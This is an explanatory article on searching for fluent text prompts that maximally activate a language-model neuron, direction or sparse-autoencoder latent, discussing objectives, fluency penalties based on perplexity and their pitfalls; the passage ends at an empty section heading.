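# Searching for Fluent Text That Maximally Activates a Language-Model Feature

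## What the search is for, and why text makes it hard

Feature visualization is a technique for finding out what one internal part of a neural network responds to. A program builds an input that makes that part respond as strongly as possible, and a person looks at the result. Researchers developed the technique on image models. In a language model the input is text, so the program searches for a short string of words that maximizes a chosen internal value. Without a constraint on readability, this search returns gibberish. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unpredictable text from that value, so that a readable string with a fairly high value can score higher than an unreadable one with a slightly higher value.

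Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar gave the technique roughly its current form in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024). They call it "dreaming" because a text prompt is not visual.

### Tokens, activations and features

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. After each token, it outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To compute these probabilities, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, which it looks up in a table. A stack of layers then updates each list, mixing in information from other positions. In Pythia-12B, the open model Thompson and colleagues used in their experiments, the list passed between layers has 5,120 numbers for each token.

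An activation is the value that a neuron, direction or SAE latent takes at one token position. It depends on the text, so one can ask which text makes it large. "Feature" here means whichever of the three is the target.

A neuron is a single unit in the middle of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that expands the list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the list again. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as the number that comes out just after the nonlinear function. A direction is more general. It assigns a weight to every entry in a layer's list, and the activation along it is the sum of each entry multiplied by its weight. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats neurons as the basis vectors of activation space, which makes a neuron the direction with a weight of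 one on a single unit and zero on all the others.

Single neurons can be awkward targets because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. For example, one image-model neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions that do not line up with single neurons.

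A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate those directions. From a layer's list x it computes a much longer list, f(W<sub>enc</sub>x + b<sub>enc</sub>), where W<sub>enc</sub> and b<sub>enc</sub> are learned weights and offsets and f is a simple nonlinear function. It then rebuilds x from the longer list. A penalty during training keeps nearly all of the longer list at zero for any given token, so the few active entries must together encode the content of x. Each entry of the longer list is called an SAE latent. Ideally each latent matches one concept, so Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, consider latents a more precise target than neurons.

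This low opinion of neurons is now disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. It also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled image-model neurons that started the discussion. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. The search procedure doesn't depend on who is right, because it only requires a number that varies with the text.

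### Reading a corpus, or building an input

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes searching a dataset as the standard way to interpret a feature. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the feature's activation at each token, and read the passages that scored highest, which are called dataset examples. For one Pythia neuron, Thompson and colleagues collected the top 64 out of 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of training text.

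A scan on that scale takes a lot of compute, but one pass can serve thousands of features at once. The passages are also real text, and a reader can go further down the list to see what activates the feature moderately. The main weakness is that the scan can only find text that is already in the corpus. And if a topic and a language always occur together in the corpus, a reader can't tell which of the two the feature detects.

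Feature visualization avoids the corpus by building the input from scratch. For an image model, the program starts with random noise, computes how the activation f would change with each pixel of the image x, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises f, and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Here η is a small step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. This is gradient ascent, the same procedure that trains networks, applied to the input. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) run it for 1,000 steps per image.

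This search doesn't work on its own. It produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but that a person can't recognise as anything, which Olah and colleagues describe as a kind of optical illusion for networks. So practitioners add a regularizer, which pushes the search towards images that could exist. The mildest regularizers blur the image at each step or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others jitter, rotate or rescale the image before each update, which suppresses patterns that a tiny shift would destroy. The strongest restrict the search to images that a generator network trained on real images can produce.

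With a regularizer, the search can produce recognizable patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi combined random transformations with a change of variables, adjusting the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, and got red-and-black spots for the "ladybug" output of four networks. The method also works on SAE latents. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) maximized one latent of an image classifier, and the image changed from noise to circles and then to golf balls.

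### Why a prompt cannot change a little

Every step of that recipe relies on changing the input slightly. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but as Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) note in *What does BERT dream of?*, there is no such path from the word "green" to the word "red". Each token must be an entry in the vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit to a prompt replaces a whole token.

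Testing every possible prompt is infeasible. The prompts in Thompson and colleagues' experiments are 12 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000<sup>12</sup> such prompts, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>56</sup>, and a machine that tested a billion per second would need nearly 10<sup>40</sup> years. Even changing a single token in a given prompt allows about 600,000 alternatives, and scoring each one requires a run of the model.

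An obvious workaround is to optimize embeddings instead of tokens. Embeddings are lists of ordinary numbers, so gradient ascent can adjust them as smoothly as it adjusts pixels, but it can end at inputs that match no real word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried this on 924 neurons of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT normally receives each word as a list of 30,522 numbers, one per vocabulary entry, with a one in the word's own place and zeros elsewhere. When they let gradient ascent set all 30,522 numbers freely for a single word position, the neurons reached an average activation of 42.5. The best real word for each neuron, which they found by trying the entire vocabulary, averaged 1.28, about 3% as much.

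The word nearest to the freely optimized vector was also not the most activating word in 99.7% of cases. The cosine similarity between the vector and the nearest word's embedding averaged 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, while "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that interpretations in terms of words miss most of what a neuron encodes. The figures support another reading at least as well. BERT only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so an activation of 42 for a vector that matches no token may be poor evidence of what the neuron does with language. Longer texts might produce an activation above 1.28, since the experiment tested only single words. Either way, optimizing a vector freely and then rounding it to the nearest word is a bad way to find a prompt.

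Two early projects tried to use gradient ascent and still end up with real words, through a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The input at each position is a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that sum to one and some random noise mixed in. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weights spread. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights while the temperature slowly falls, until nearly all the weight is on one token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had moderate success with this on Imaginet, a small model that they trained on about 566,000 image captions. Their five-word phrases activated the target neurons more than the best phrases from a corpus did. For one neuron, the best corpus phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.4, and Gumbel-Softmax found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", at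 64.5. The new phrase is still mostly about food but is ungrammatical, which is unsurprising because the objective didn't reward grammar.

The same method mostly failed on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten strongest sentences in a corpus, so any improvement would have been a gain over corpus search. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the text was gibberish. In other runs, the falling temperature forced the blend to settle on real tokens, and the activation never returned to its starting value. In one failure they traced in detail, the best word for the open slot was "hands", but the procedure had shrunk its weight early on and could not return to it. It ended up choosing between three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. They also found that "for" activated the neuron strongly but its neighbours in embedding space did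 little, which leaves gradient ascent no slope to follow toward such an isolated word.

Later methods mostly don't use blends. They always keep a prompt of real tokens and swap whole tokens, and many use the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. The output is then always a valid string of tokens, though it can still be nonsense.

### Putting a number on fluency

Fluent text makes up a tiny part of all possible prompts, and nothing keeps a search that maximizes only activation within that part. The resulting disfluent text is the counterpart of the noise in optimized images, and it needs its own regularizer. Language models can supply one because they are built to predict text. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about three guys standing on a sidewalk, which a language model assigns a much higher probability than the same words in scrambled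 order.

Cross-entropy scores a text by its average surprise per token. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it based on the preceding tokens, and is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy.

Suppose a model assigns the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Their surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats. The average, called the cross-entropy, is 2.30, and the perplexity is e<sup>2.30</sup>, or 10. This is the same perplexity as choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

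Short texts have higher cross-entropy than people used to language-model statistics might expect, because the model has little context. Thompson and colleagues measured 12-token slices of the Pile with Pythia-12B and found an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 40 at the mean and 121 one standard deviation above it. Cross-entropy is also only a proxy for fluency. Graham and colleagues note that text with very low cross-entropy often repeats the same word.

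The objective then fits on one line. For a prompt t with activation f(t), the search maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \cdot \text{cross-entropy}(t)$$

where λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets the price of unpredictable text. Two prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for the same neuron, in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, show what the price does. (Both stop in mid-word, presumably on the way to "unscathed".)

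| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un | 4.95 | 4.44 | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 8.69 | 5.88 | −1.94 |

The garbled prompt scores higher at the lower λ, and the readable one scores higher at the higher λ. For this pair, the ranking switches at a λ of about 0.42. With λ at zero, the search may return nonsense that activates the feature strongly, while a very large λ makes the feature almost irrelevant and favours bland, predictable text. Thompson and colleagues found that the best value varies widely from feature to feature, so their algorithm keeps a population of prompts under different values of λ.

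For any given λ, the formula defines the target as the text that activates the feature most, after a deduction for being improbable. That text shows what the feature responds to at the top of its range, but the feature can behave differently at lower activations. In one Pythia neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied, activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases such as "for example". Many other prompts produced activations up to 5, and a search for the maximum would miss all of them.

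## Choosing what to maximise

In the objective f(t) − λ · cross-entropy(t), f can be any quantity that a program can compute from the prompt t and differentiate. The researcher has to choose f before the search starts, and some choices give the search no useful gradient.

### Outputs, directions, latents and neurons

The easiest target to check is a word in the model's output. Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives each vocabulary entry a score called a logit. Thompson and colleagues maximised the logit of a chosen token g minus the logit of its strongest rival:

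$$f(t) = m(t)_g - \max_{i \neq g} m(t)_i$$

Here m(t)<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i after the prompt t. A positive logit difference means g is the model's top prediction. With "dog" as the target and the word banned from the prompt, the search found "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which has a logit difference of 3.24 and a perplexity of 208. One prompt for "AI" ends in "It's data, everything an", where "an" is the right article for "AI". Anyone can judge whether these prompts make sense, so output words are a good test of a search method. They are less informative about the model's internals, because many different internal computations can produce the same word.

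The rival can also be a specific word. In a story by Graham and colleagues, a hiker reaches the summit and is either "injured" or "triumphant". The search rewrote an earlier sentence so that the hiker "chose unsuitable gear", which raised the logit of "injured" relative to "triumphant".

A direction in activation space is the most flexible target. Thompson and colleagues used

$$f(t) = \left(\frac{x_L(t) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right)^{T} v$$

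where x<sub>L</sub>(t) is the list of numbers at layer L, μ<sub>L</sub> and σ<sub>L</sub> are the usual mean and spread of its entries, and v is the direction. Standardising keeps a few entries with large values from dominating the sum. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers, to see how far a search could push the model's internal state. A random direction has no reason to match a concept, so the prompts it yields explain little. Directions are more useful when they come from somewhere, for example from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations.

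SAE latents come with the most supporting material. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists dataset examples and automatically written descriptions for the latents of several open models. Cardoso and colleagues chose latents partly because they could compare their prompts with dataset examples without scanning a corpus. However, someone must already have trained an SAE on the right layer of the right model. Some latents are also poor targets. Graham and colleagues excluded those that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%, because results for a latent that is nearly always on or nearly always off are hard to interpret.

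Neurons need no second network, and the case for using them got stronger in late 2026. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that a neuron has one main job in roughly 90% of cases and two related jobs in about 7%, while 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on how many weak activations one counts, since a neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. For strong activations alone, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though from small samples. A maximising search looks for strong activations, so mixed weak responses matter less here than they would elsewhere.

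Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is weaker support for feature visualization, which only shows what makes a neuron fire. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. A search might return text about passwords or scripture, and a reader would have trouble guessing from either that the neuron promotes a name.

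*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the claim that neurons are clean. It measures how many neurons must be kept on each token to leave the predictions of 23 open models almost unchanged. The number rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Each of those neurons could still have a single function, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% figure. But in a large model, the text that maximises one neuron explains very little of what happens at a token. A neuron is now a reasonable default target for a model without a published SAE, but where a good SAE exists, the ready-made dataset examples are still a reason to choose latents.

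### Positive and negative activations

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding its activation a, multiplied by one fixed vector w, to the list of numbers that passes between layers. A positive a pushes that list along w, and a negative a pushes it the opposite way. Cammarata therefore treats the two signs as separate "poles" with separate functions. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd.

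A neuron therefore needs two searches, one that maximises f and one that maximises −f, because the first alone can miss everything important. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate and a second number, and the gate has to be open for the product to be large. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative. Its positive activations are by-products of a nearly closed gate, and a search for the maximum would target only these.

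Some targets are worth searching only for large positive activations, because they have no strong negative ones. SAE latents are never negative, and the nonlinear function in Pythia-12B (GELU) cannot output less than about −0.17.

### Where to read the activation

A 12-token prompt produces 12 activations of the feature, but the search maximises a single number. That number can be the activation at the last token, the largest activation at any token, or the average over all tokens.

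Cardoso and colleagues use the activation at the last position as the score. In the models discussed here, an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so this lets every token in the prompt affect the score. If the score is instead the maximum over all positions, text after the peak doesn't affect it but still counts in the fluency penalty.

Reading the activation at the last position causes trouble for methods that only append tokens, such as beam search. At each step, beam search adds a likely token to the end of each prompt in a set and keeps the best results. Every added token moves the position at which the activation is read. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". Once a prompt ends in "foo", any other next token drops the score to zero, so the search keeps adding "foo" and ends up with "foo foo foo".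 A better prompt might keep a single "foo" at the end and improve the words before it, but a method that only appends can't change those words. They therefore insert some tokens at random positions in the middle of the prompt, drawn from the model's predictions for those positions.

Graham and colleagues mainly targeted the maximum activation in prompts of 36 tokens. On 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, they compared this target with the mean activation. They tested Thompson and colleagues' Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) and two variants of their own. In EPO-Assist, the language model GPT-4o periodically rewrites the prompts, and in EPO-Inpainting, a second model periodically fills in the less important tokens. They also ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older method with no fluency penalty. The table gives the share of latents on which one method beat another, counting only prompts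 with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Each column compares the methods on the measure they targeted, either maximum or mean activation.

| Comparison | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| EPO beats GCG | 92% | 30% |
| EPO-Assist beats GCG | 94% | 37% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats GCG | 92% | 39% |
| EPO beats dataset examples | 95% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist beats dataset examples | 95% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting beats dataset examples | 97% | 50% |
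| GCG beats dataset examples | 69% | 75% |

GCG goes from clearly the worst of the four search methods to the best. The order of the two EPO variants also reverses, with EPO-Inpainting beating EPO-Assist on 56% of latents under the maximum but only 35% under the mean.

GCG found an acceptably fluent prompt for 80 latents when the target was the maximum activation and for 98 when it was the mean. Repetition probably explains much of this rise. If one word activates a latent, repeating it in every position is the surest way to get a high mean, and a repeated word is also easy to predict, which keeps the cross-entropy down. Graham and colleagues noticed a cluster of GCG's prompts with high mean activation and fairly low cross-entropy.

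The mean is also a poor basis for comparison. A dataset example often has one strong activation in a long stretch of near-zero ones, so its mean is small, and dividing by it gives unstable ratios. GCG's normalised mean activations have a median of 4.7 but an average of 21, and range from −119 to 638. Graham and colleagues prefer the maximum, partly because Neuronpedia ranks its examples that way. The mean is a natural choice only for a feature that stays active through a whole passage, such as a detector of French text, and even then someone should check the results for repeated words.

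### When the latent is off

For SAE latents, the gradient that guides many searches is often useless at the start, because of the function that keeps most latents at zero. Let z be the value that the SAE computes for a latent before applying that function. The two common choices are

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z) \qquad \text{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

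where θ is a learned threshold. When z is below the threshold, a small change in z leaves the output at exactly zero. The derivative is then zero for every possible substitution, and the gradient can't tell a helpful token from a useless one. If the objective includes a fluency penalty, the only gradient left is the penalty's, which steers the search towards bland text.

The latent is normally inactive at the start of a search. If it fires on 0.1% of tokens, a random 36-token passage has about a 3.5% chance of activating it anywhere and a 0.1% chance of activating it at the last position.

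The remedy is to maximise a quantity that still varies when the latent is off. One option is z, and another is the dot product between the model's activation vector and the latent's direction, without the SAE's learned offset. A third is to add a constant to z before applying ReLU, so that moderately negative values become positive and have a gradient.

These substitutes are on a different scale from the activations that Neuronpedia publishes. Suppose a latent has a learned offset of −4 and a threshold of 3. If the dot product is 12, z is 8 and so is the published activation, but a search on the dot product would record 12. If the dot product falls to 5, z is 1 and the latent is off, but the search would still record 5. Some implementations also take the dot product with the direction that the SAE uses to rebuild its input, which generally differs from the one it uses to detect the latent.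 This can change even the ranking of two prompts.

The safe procedure is to search with the substitute and then run the finished prompts through the complete SAE. Some published results show signs of mixed scales. Graham and colleagues report normalised activations as low as −4.36, which a JumpReLU latent can't produce, so some of their values must come from before the threshold. One of their dataset examples also scored 35 times the recorded maximum for its latent. Either the two numbers measure different things, or the passage activates the latent much more strongly in a short prompt than it did in the corpus.

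### Scale, length and fixed text

The effect of the penalty weight λ depends on the scale of f. Thompson and colleagues chose values from 0.1 to 10 for targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and warn that other targets need rescaling or different settings. For example, a substitution that adds 5% of the peak activation raises f by 0.25 for a neuron that peaks at 5 and by 10 for a latent that peaks at 200. At a λ of 10, the neuron's gain offsets a rise in cross-entropy of only 0.025 nats, while the latent's offsets a rise of 1 nat. Scale is a practical problem for SAE latents because peak activations tend to be much higher in later layers, as Cardoso and colleagues show for Gemma 2 2B.

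Dividing f by the activation of the strongest dataset example fixes this, if that number is available. Without a corpus, one can divide f by its standard deviation over random prompts. Thompson and colleagues standardised their results for random directions this way, using 1,024 random prompts per direction, because some directions are much easier to activate than others.

Prompt length matters in a similar way. Cardoso and colleagues used 10 tokens, Thompson and colleagues 12, and Graham and colleagues 36. Cross-entropy is an average over tokens, so an odd token raises it less in a longer prompt. A token that adds 12 nats of surprise raises the average by 1 nat in a 12-token prompt and by a third of a nat in a 36-token one, so the same λ penalises it less in the longer prompt. The best length also depends on how much context the feature uses, because extra tokens are mostly filler if the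 feature depends mainly on the last few. Thompson and colleagues found that a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia-12B depends heavily on the last few tokens, whereas one in layer 17 also responds to earlier words.

Part of the prompt can stay fixed. A chat model's input normally begins with a marker that opens the user's turn, so it makes sense to put that marker first and let the search edit only what follows. This also keeps odd tokens out of the first position. In the story tasks of Graham and colleagues, fixed sentences surround the one that the search may rewrite. The result then shows what activates the feature in that setting and may not carry over to others.

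### Two latents at once

An objective can also combine two features, to find out whether a single text can activate both and what that text looks like. If the objective is the sum of the two activations, it can be high even when only one feature is active. A text that activates one feature at 20 and the other at 0 scores 20, while a text that activates both at 5 scores only 10. If one feature is easier to activate, the search can increase the sum by activating only that one.

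Cardoso and colleagues instead used the L<sub>0.1</sub> norm, which they took from an earlier experiment on GPT-2 Small:

$$L_{0.1}(a, b) = \left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

The small exponent flattens large values, so raising the weaker activation increases the score far more than raising the stronger one. The lopsided prompt still scores 20, but the balanced one now scores 5,120. Activations of 9 and 1 score about 3,260, so a somewhat unbalanced prompt can still score highly as long as neither latent is off. The inputs must be non-negative, so the GPT-2 experiment added an offset to each activation and applied ReLU. The huge scores bring back the problem of scale, because an ordinary λ would have little effect against them.

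The GPT-2 experiment paired a latent for the legalization of drugs such as cannabis with a latent for Wonder Woman. A few minutes of writing prompts by hand produced a sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis that ended in "Wonder-weed". It activated the Wonder Woman latent on "Wonder-" and the legalization latent on "weed". The search made both fire on the single token "Wonder", but only with a very low fluency penalty, and neither latent reached its own maximum. The handwritten sentence would count as a success if the readout took each latent's maximum anywhere in the prompt, but not if it required both to fire at the same position.

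Some pairs can't meet that stricter condition because, as Cardoso and colleagues point out, two latents that each fire on a narrow set of words may have no token in common. They had more success when at least one of the pair responds to a wide context. One such latent in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B is active in text about the Marvel films, and another in text about magnets. The prompt found for both contains the phrase "Stark magnet first unveiled as the", where "Stark" is presumably Tony Stark, the Marvel character. The last token, "the", is unrelated to either subject, but both latents can be active there because they respond to the words before it.

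## Measuring fluency: the model's own perplexity or another model's

The fluency penalty is built from token probabilities. These have to come from some language model, though not necessarily the one under study. Written out in full, the objective is

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p_m(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and p<sub>m</sub> is the probability that the scoring model m assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. The sum divided by n is the prompt's cross-entropy. The exponential of the cross-entropy is called self-perplexity if m is also the model whose feature the search targets, and reference-model perplexity otherwise. Thompson et al., Graham et al. and Cardoso et al. all used self-perplexity in their searches.

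### What each scorer costs

Measuring self-perplexity takes almost no extra compute, because one run of the model on a candidate prompt yields both the activation and the next-token probabilities. A single backward pass also gives the gradients for both halves of the objective, since both depend on the same one-hot vectors (lists with a one in the chosen token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere).

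When fluency is measured by the model's own perplexity, the search can exploit any error in the model's probabilities. If the model assigns a high probability to some odd string, nothing else in the objective penalizes it. The activation and the fluency penalty may also not be independent. For example, a latent that detects repetition may also make the model predict more repetition, which lowers the penalty on the text that activates it.

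A reference model can be larger than the studied model and trained on different data, so it is less likely to have the same errors. Thompson and colleagues report that using larger scoring models produced prompts that people found easier to understand. They give no figures, and the paper's experiments use Pythia-12B as both the studied model and the scorer. A larger scorer is also necessarily a different model, so it is unclear whether size or independence explains the reported improvement.

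The reference model can contribute gradients only if it uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) as the model being studied. The search uses gradients to estimate how the objective would change if each vocabulary entry were placed at each position. It can add the two models' gradients directly only if the entries and positions match. With different tokenizers, entry 4,217 might be "dog" in one model and a bracket in the other, and one model may split a word into two tokens while the other splits it into three. The program can still convert one model's tokens into plain text and split that text again for the other model, but this conversion has no derivative, so gradients can't pass through it.

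Ranking candidates requires only a score for each text, so any language model can do it. Even a reference model with a different tokenizer can help select candidates during the search, as long as something else supplies the gradients, but this takes much more compute than ranking only the final population. With the settings of Thompson and colleagues, each iteration produces 8 × 32 = 256 candidates, so the reference model would have to score 76,800 texts over 300 iterations, rather than the eight in the final population.

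Scoring fluency with a model that has a different tokenizer brings two complications. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more pieces spreads the total surprise over more tokens, so average surprise per token isn't comparable between scorers. Surprise per character is a fairer measure. The search can also arrive at a token sequence that the studied model's own tokenizer would never produce from the corresponding text. Feeding that text back in may then give a different activation, so the activation is worth measuring again after retokenizing the text.

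### Bad text with a low perplexity

Repetition is the best-known way to get a misleadingly low perplexity. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, scored these texts with OLMo2-13B, an open model that had not written any of them:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", and so on | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
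| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop gets the best score and a grammatical question gets the worst. Nearly all of a loop's surprisal is at the start, so its average surprisal per word falls as the prompt gets longer. Suppose a word has a surprisal of 9 nats the first time, 3 the second time and 0.1 each time after that. Twelve copies then have a cross-entropy of 1.1 nats per word, and 36 copies have a cross-entropy of 0.43, which is a perplexity of about 1.5.

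A stronger scorer doesn't fix this, because repetitive text really is predictable. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used Llama 3.1 8B to score text from weaker models with altered activations. The perplexities did not match separate ratings of coherence, and repetition is the suspected reason.

Researchers who evaluate text generators often add a measure of variety called unigram entropy, which is low when a few tokens make up most of a text and high when the text uses many tokens about equally often. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), this catches the extreme failures, but small differences in entropy can still reverse a ranking by perplexity. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) presents simple samplers that need no training and produce ungrammatical word lists or loops, yet match or beat trained language models on perplexity and unigram entropy. Prompt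 search optimizes such a score even harder, because it tests thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score best.

The model's own perplexity can also be a poor measure of fluency at the first token. In one set of experiments with an instruction-tuned Gemma 1 2B, the model's predictions after the start marker were concentrated on word fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu", and the optimized prompts tended to open with them. This continued even when the search stopped drawing replacement tokens from the model's predictions, because the perplexity penalty itself favoured the fragments. The model may predict them because a turn marker nearly always follows the start marker in a chat model's training data, so it gets little practice at predicting anything else there. Starting every prompt with the user-turn marker produced sensible first tokens, although they varied little.

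Some evaluations leave the first token out of the score. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) does this for texts of 1,024 tokens, where one unscored token makes almost no difference. In a 12-token prompt, it would leave a twelfth of the text unscored, so the search could choose an improbable first token without a direct penalty.

An average can also hide a single bad token. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a strong version of this for models copying strings of bits. If a transformer of a common type can copy some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average surprise on them approaches zero. They tested this with a string of 0s and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final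 1 correctly collapsed, while the average surprise on the two strings converged. Gemma 3 4B showed the same trends, with more noise. They were studying how to choose between models, but the arithmetic applies equally to prompts. Recording the largest single-token surprise alongside the average would expose a prompt that is fluent apart from one absurd word.

### Good text with a high perplexity

Short texts score worse than long ones, as the carrot question shows and as *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found. A threshold that suits a paragraph would therefore reject many good 12-token prompts. The paper also found that punctuation marks can change the score a lot.

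Unusual subject matter also raises perplexity. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) compares "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". The sentences are equally fluent, but a language model will probably assign the second a higher perplexity because Tuvalu appears less often in its training data. In general, according to *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), a string's probability reflects both how likely anyone is to express that message and whether the string expresses it correctly. People on Earth are more likely to write "The moon emerges" than "The moons emerge", though both are grammatical.

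This matters more for feature visualization than for most uses of perplexity. If a latent detects Tuvalu, every prompt that mentions Tuvalu is penalized for it, which biases the search toward more common places that activate the latent less. The best activation at a given cross-entropy may therefore be lower for features with rare subjects, even if fluent text activates them just as strongly.

Original style can also raise perplexity. As an example, Macocco and colleagues cite a description of a sound by one of the fine-tuned models they tested, "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

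### Where to draw the line

A fluency threshold makes sense only relative to ordinary text of the same length, scored by the same model. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of 403) as within the range of normal text, because 6 is about two standard deviations above the Pile's average of 3.7 for 12 tokens. Graham and colleagues accept cross-entropies from 3 to 9 (perplexities of 20 to 8,103). They chose these limits to match human-written text, and the lower limit is meant to exclude repetition.

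The prompts below, all from Thompson and colleagues, show what these limits let through.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Perplexity | Below 6? | From 3 to 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 3.37 | 29 | yes | yes |
| Wendel Code and SA 24-9:9 limited a | 5.93 | 378 | yes | yes |
| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 7.09 | 1,204 | no | yes |
| UCLA work, The CW incarnative ABC form currently 24 USA | 8.97 | 7,854 | no | yes |
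| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 11.96 | 156,520 | no | no |

In the stricter sense, a "fluent" prompt is about as predictable as an excerpt from the Pile, which contains legal citations, code and lists as well as prose. The prompt "company-phone-number,email-address Exsample" is not a good sentence, but its cross-entropy of 3.89 is close to the Pile's average. In the looser sense, a fluent prompt may be mostly recognisable words with no grammar connecting them. Graham and colleagues' upper limit, a cross-entropy of 9, is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean for 12-token slices. Their prompts are 36 tokens long, and ordinary text is more predictable at that length, so the limit is even more generous for them.

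The choice of limit strongly affects the results. Thompson and colleagues list the best trade-offs they found for six neurons, with one run for each. Across these neurons, raising the limit from 6 to 9 increases the highest acceptable activation by 12% to 50%. The activations that two papers report for "fluent" prompts can therefore differ by this much even if both papers use the same search method.

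The filter is meant to select fluent text, but its lower limit of 3 probably rejects much of it for being too predictable. If cross-entropies in the Pile are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of ordinary 12-token slices fall below 3, and the share should be higher at 36 tokens. The counts that Graham and colleagues give for Gemma latents are consistent with this. The range from 3 to 9 retains 90% of the prompts from EPO (754 of 838), 79% of the dataset examples, which are real text, and only 43% of the passages that GPT-4o wrote for the same latents. Presumably most of the rejected GPT-4o passages were too predictable, since GPT-4o rarely writes gibberish.

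In the story task, where the search rewrites one short sentence, the same range retains 95% of GPT-4o's sentences and all 67 human-written ones. The difference in length probably explains much of this contrast, which is a good reason to recalibrate the limits for each prompt length.

### Whether human ratings agree

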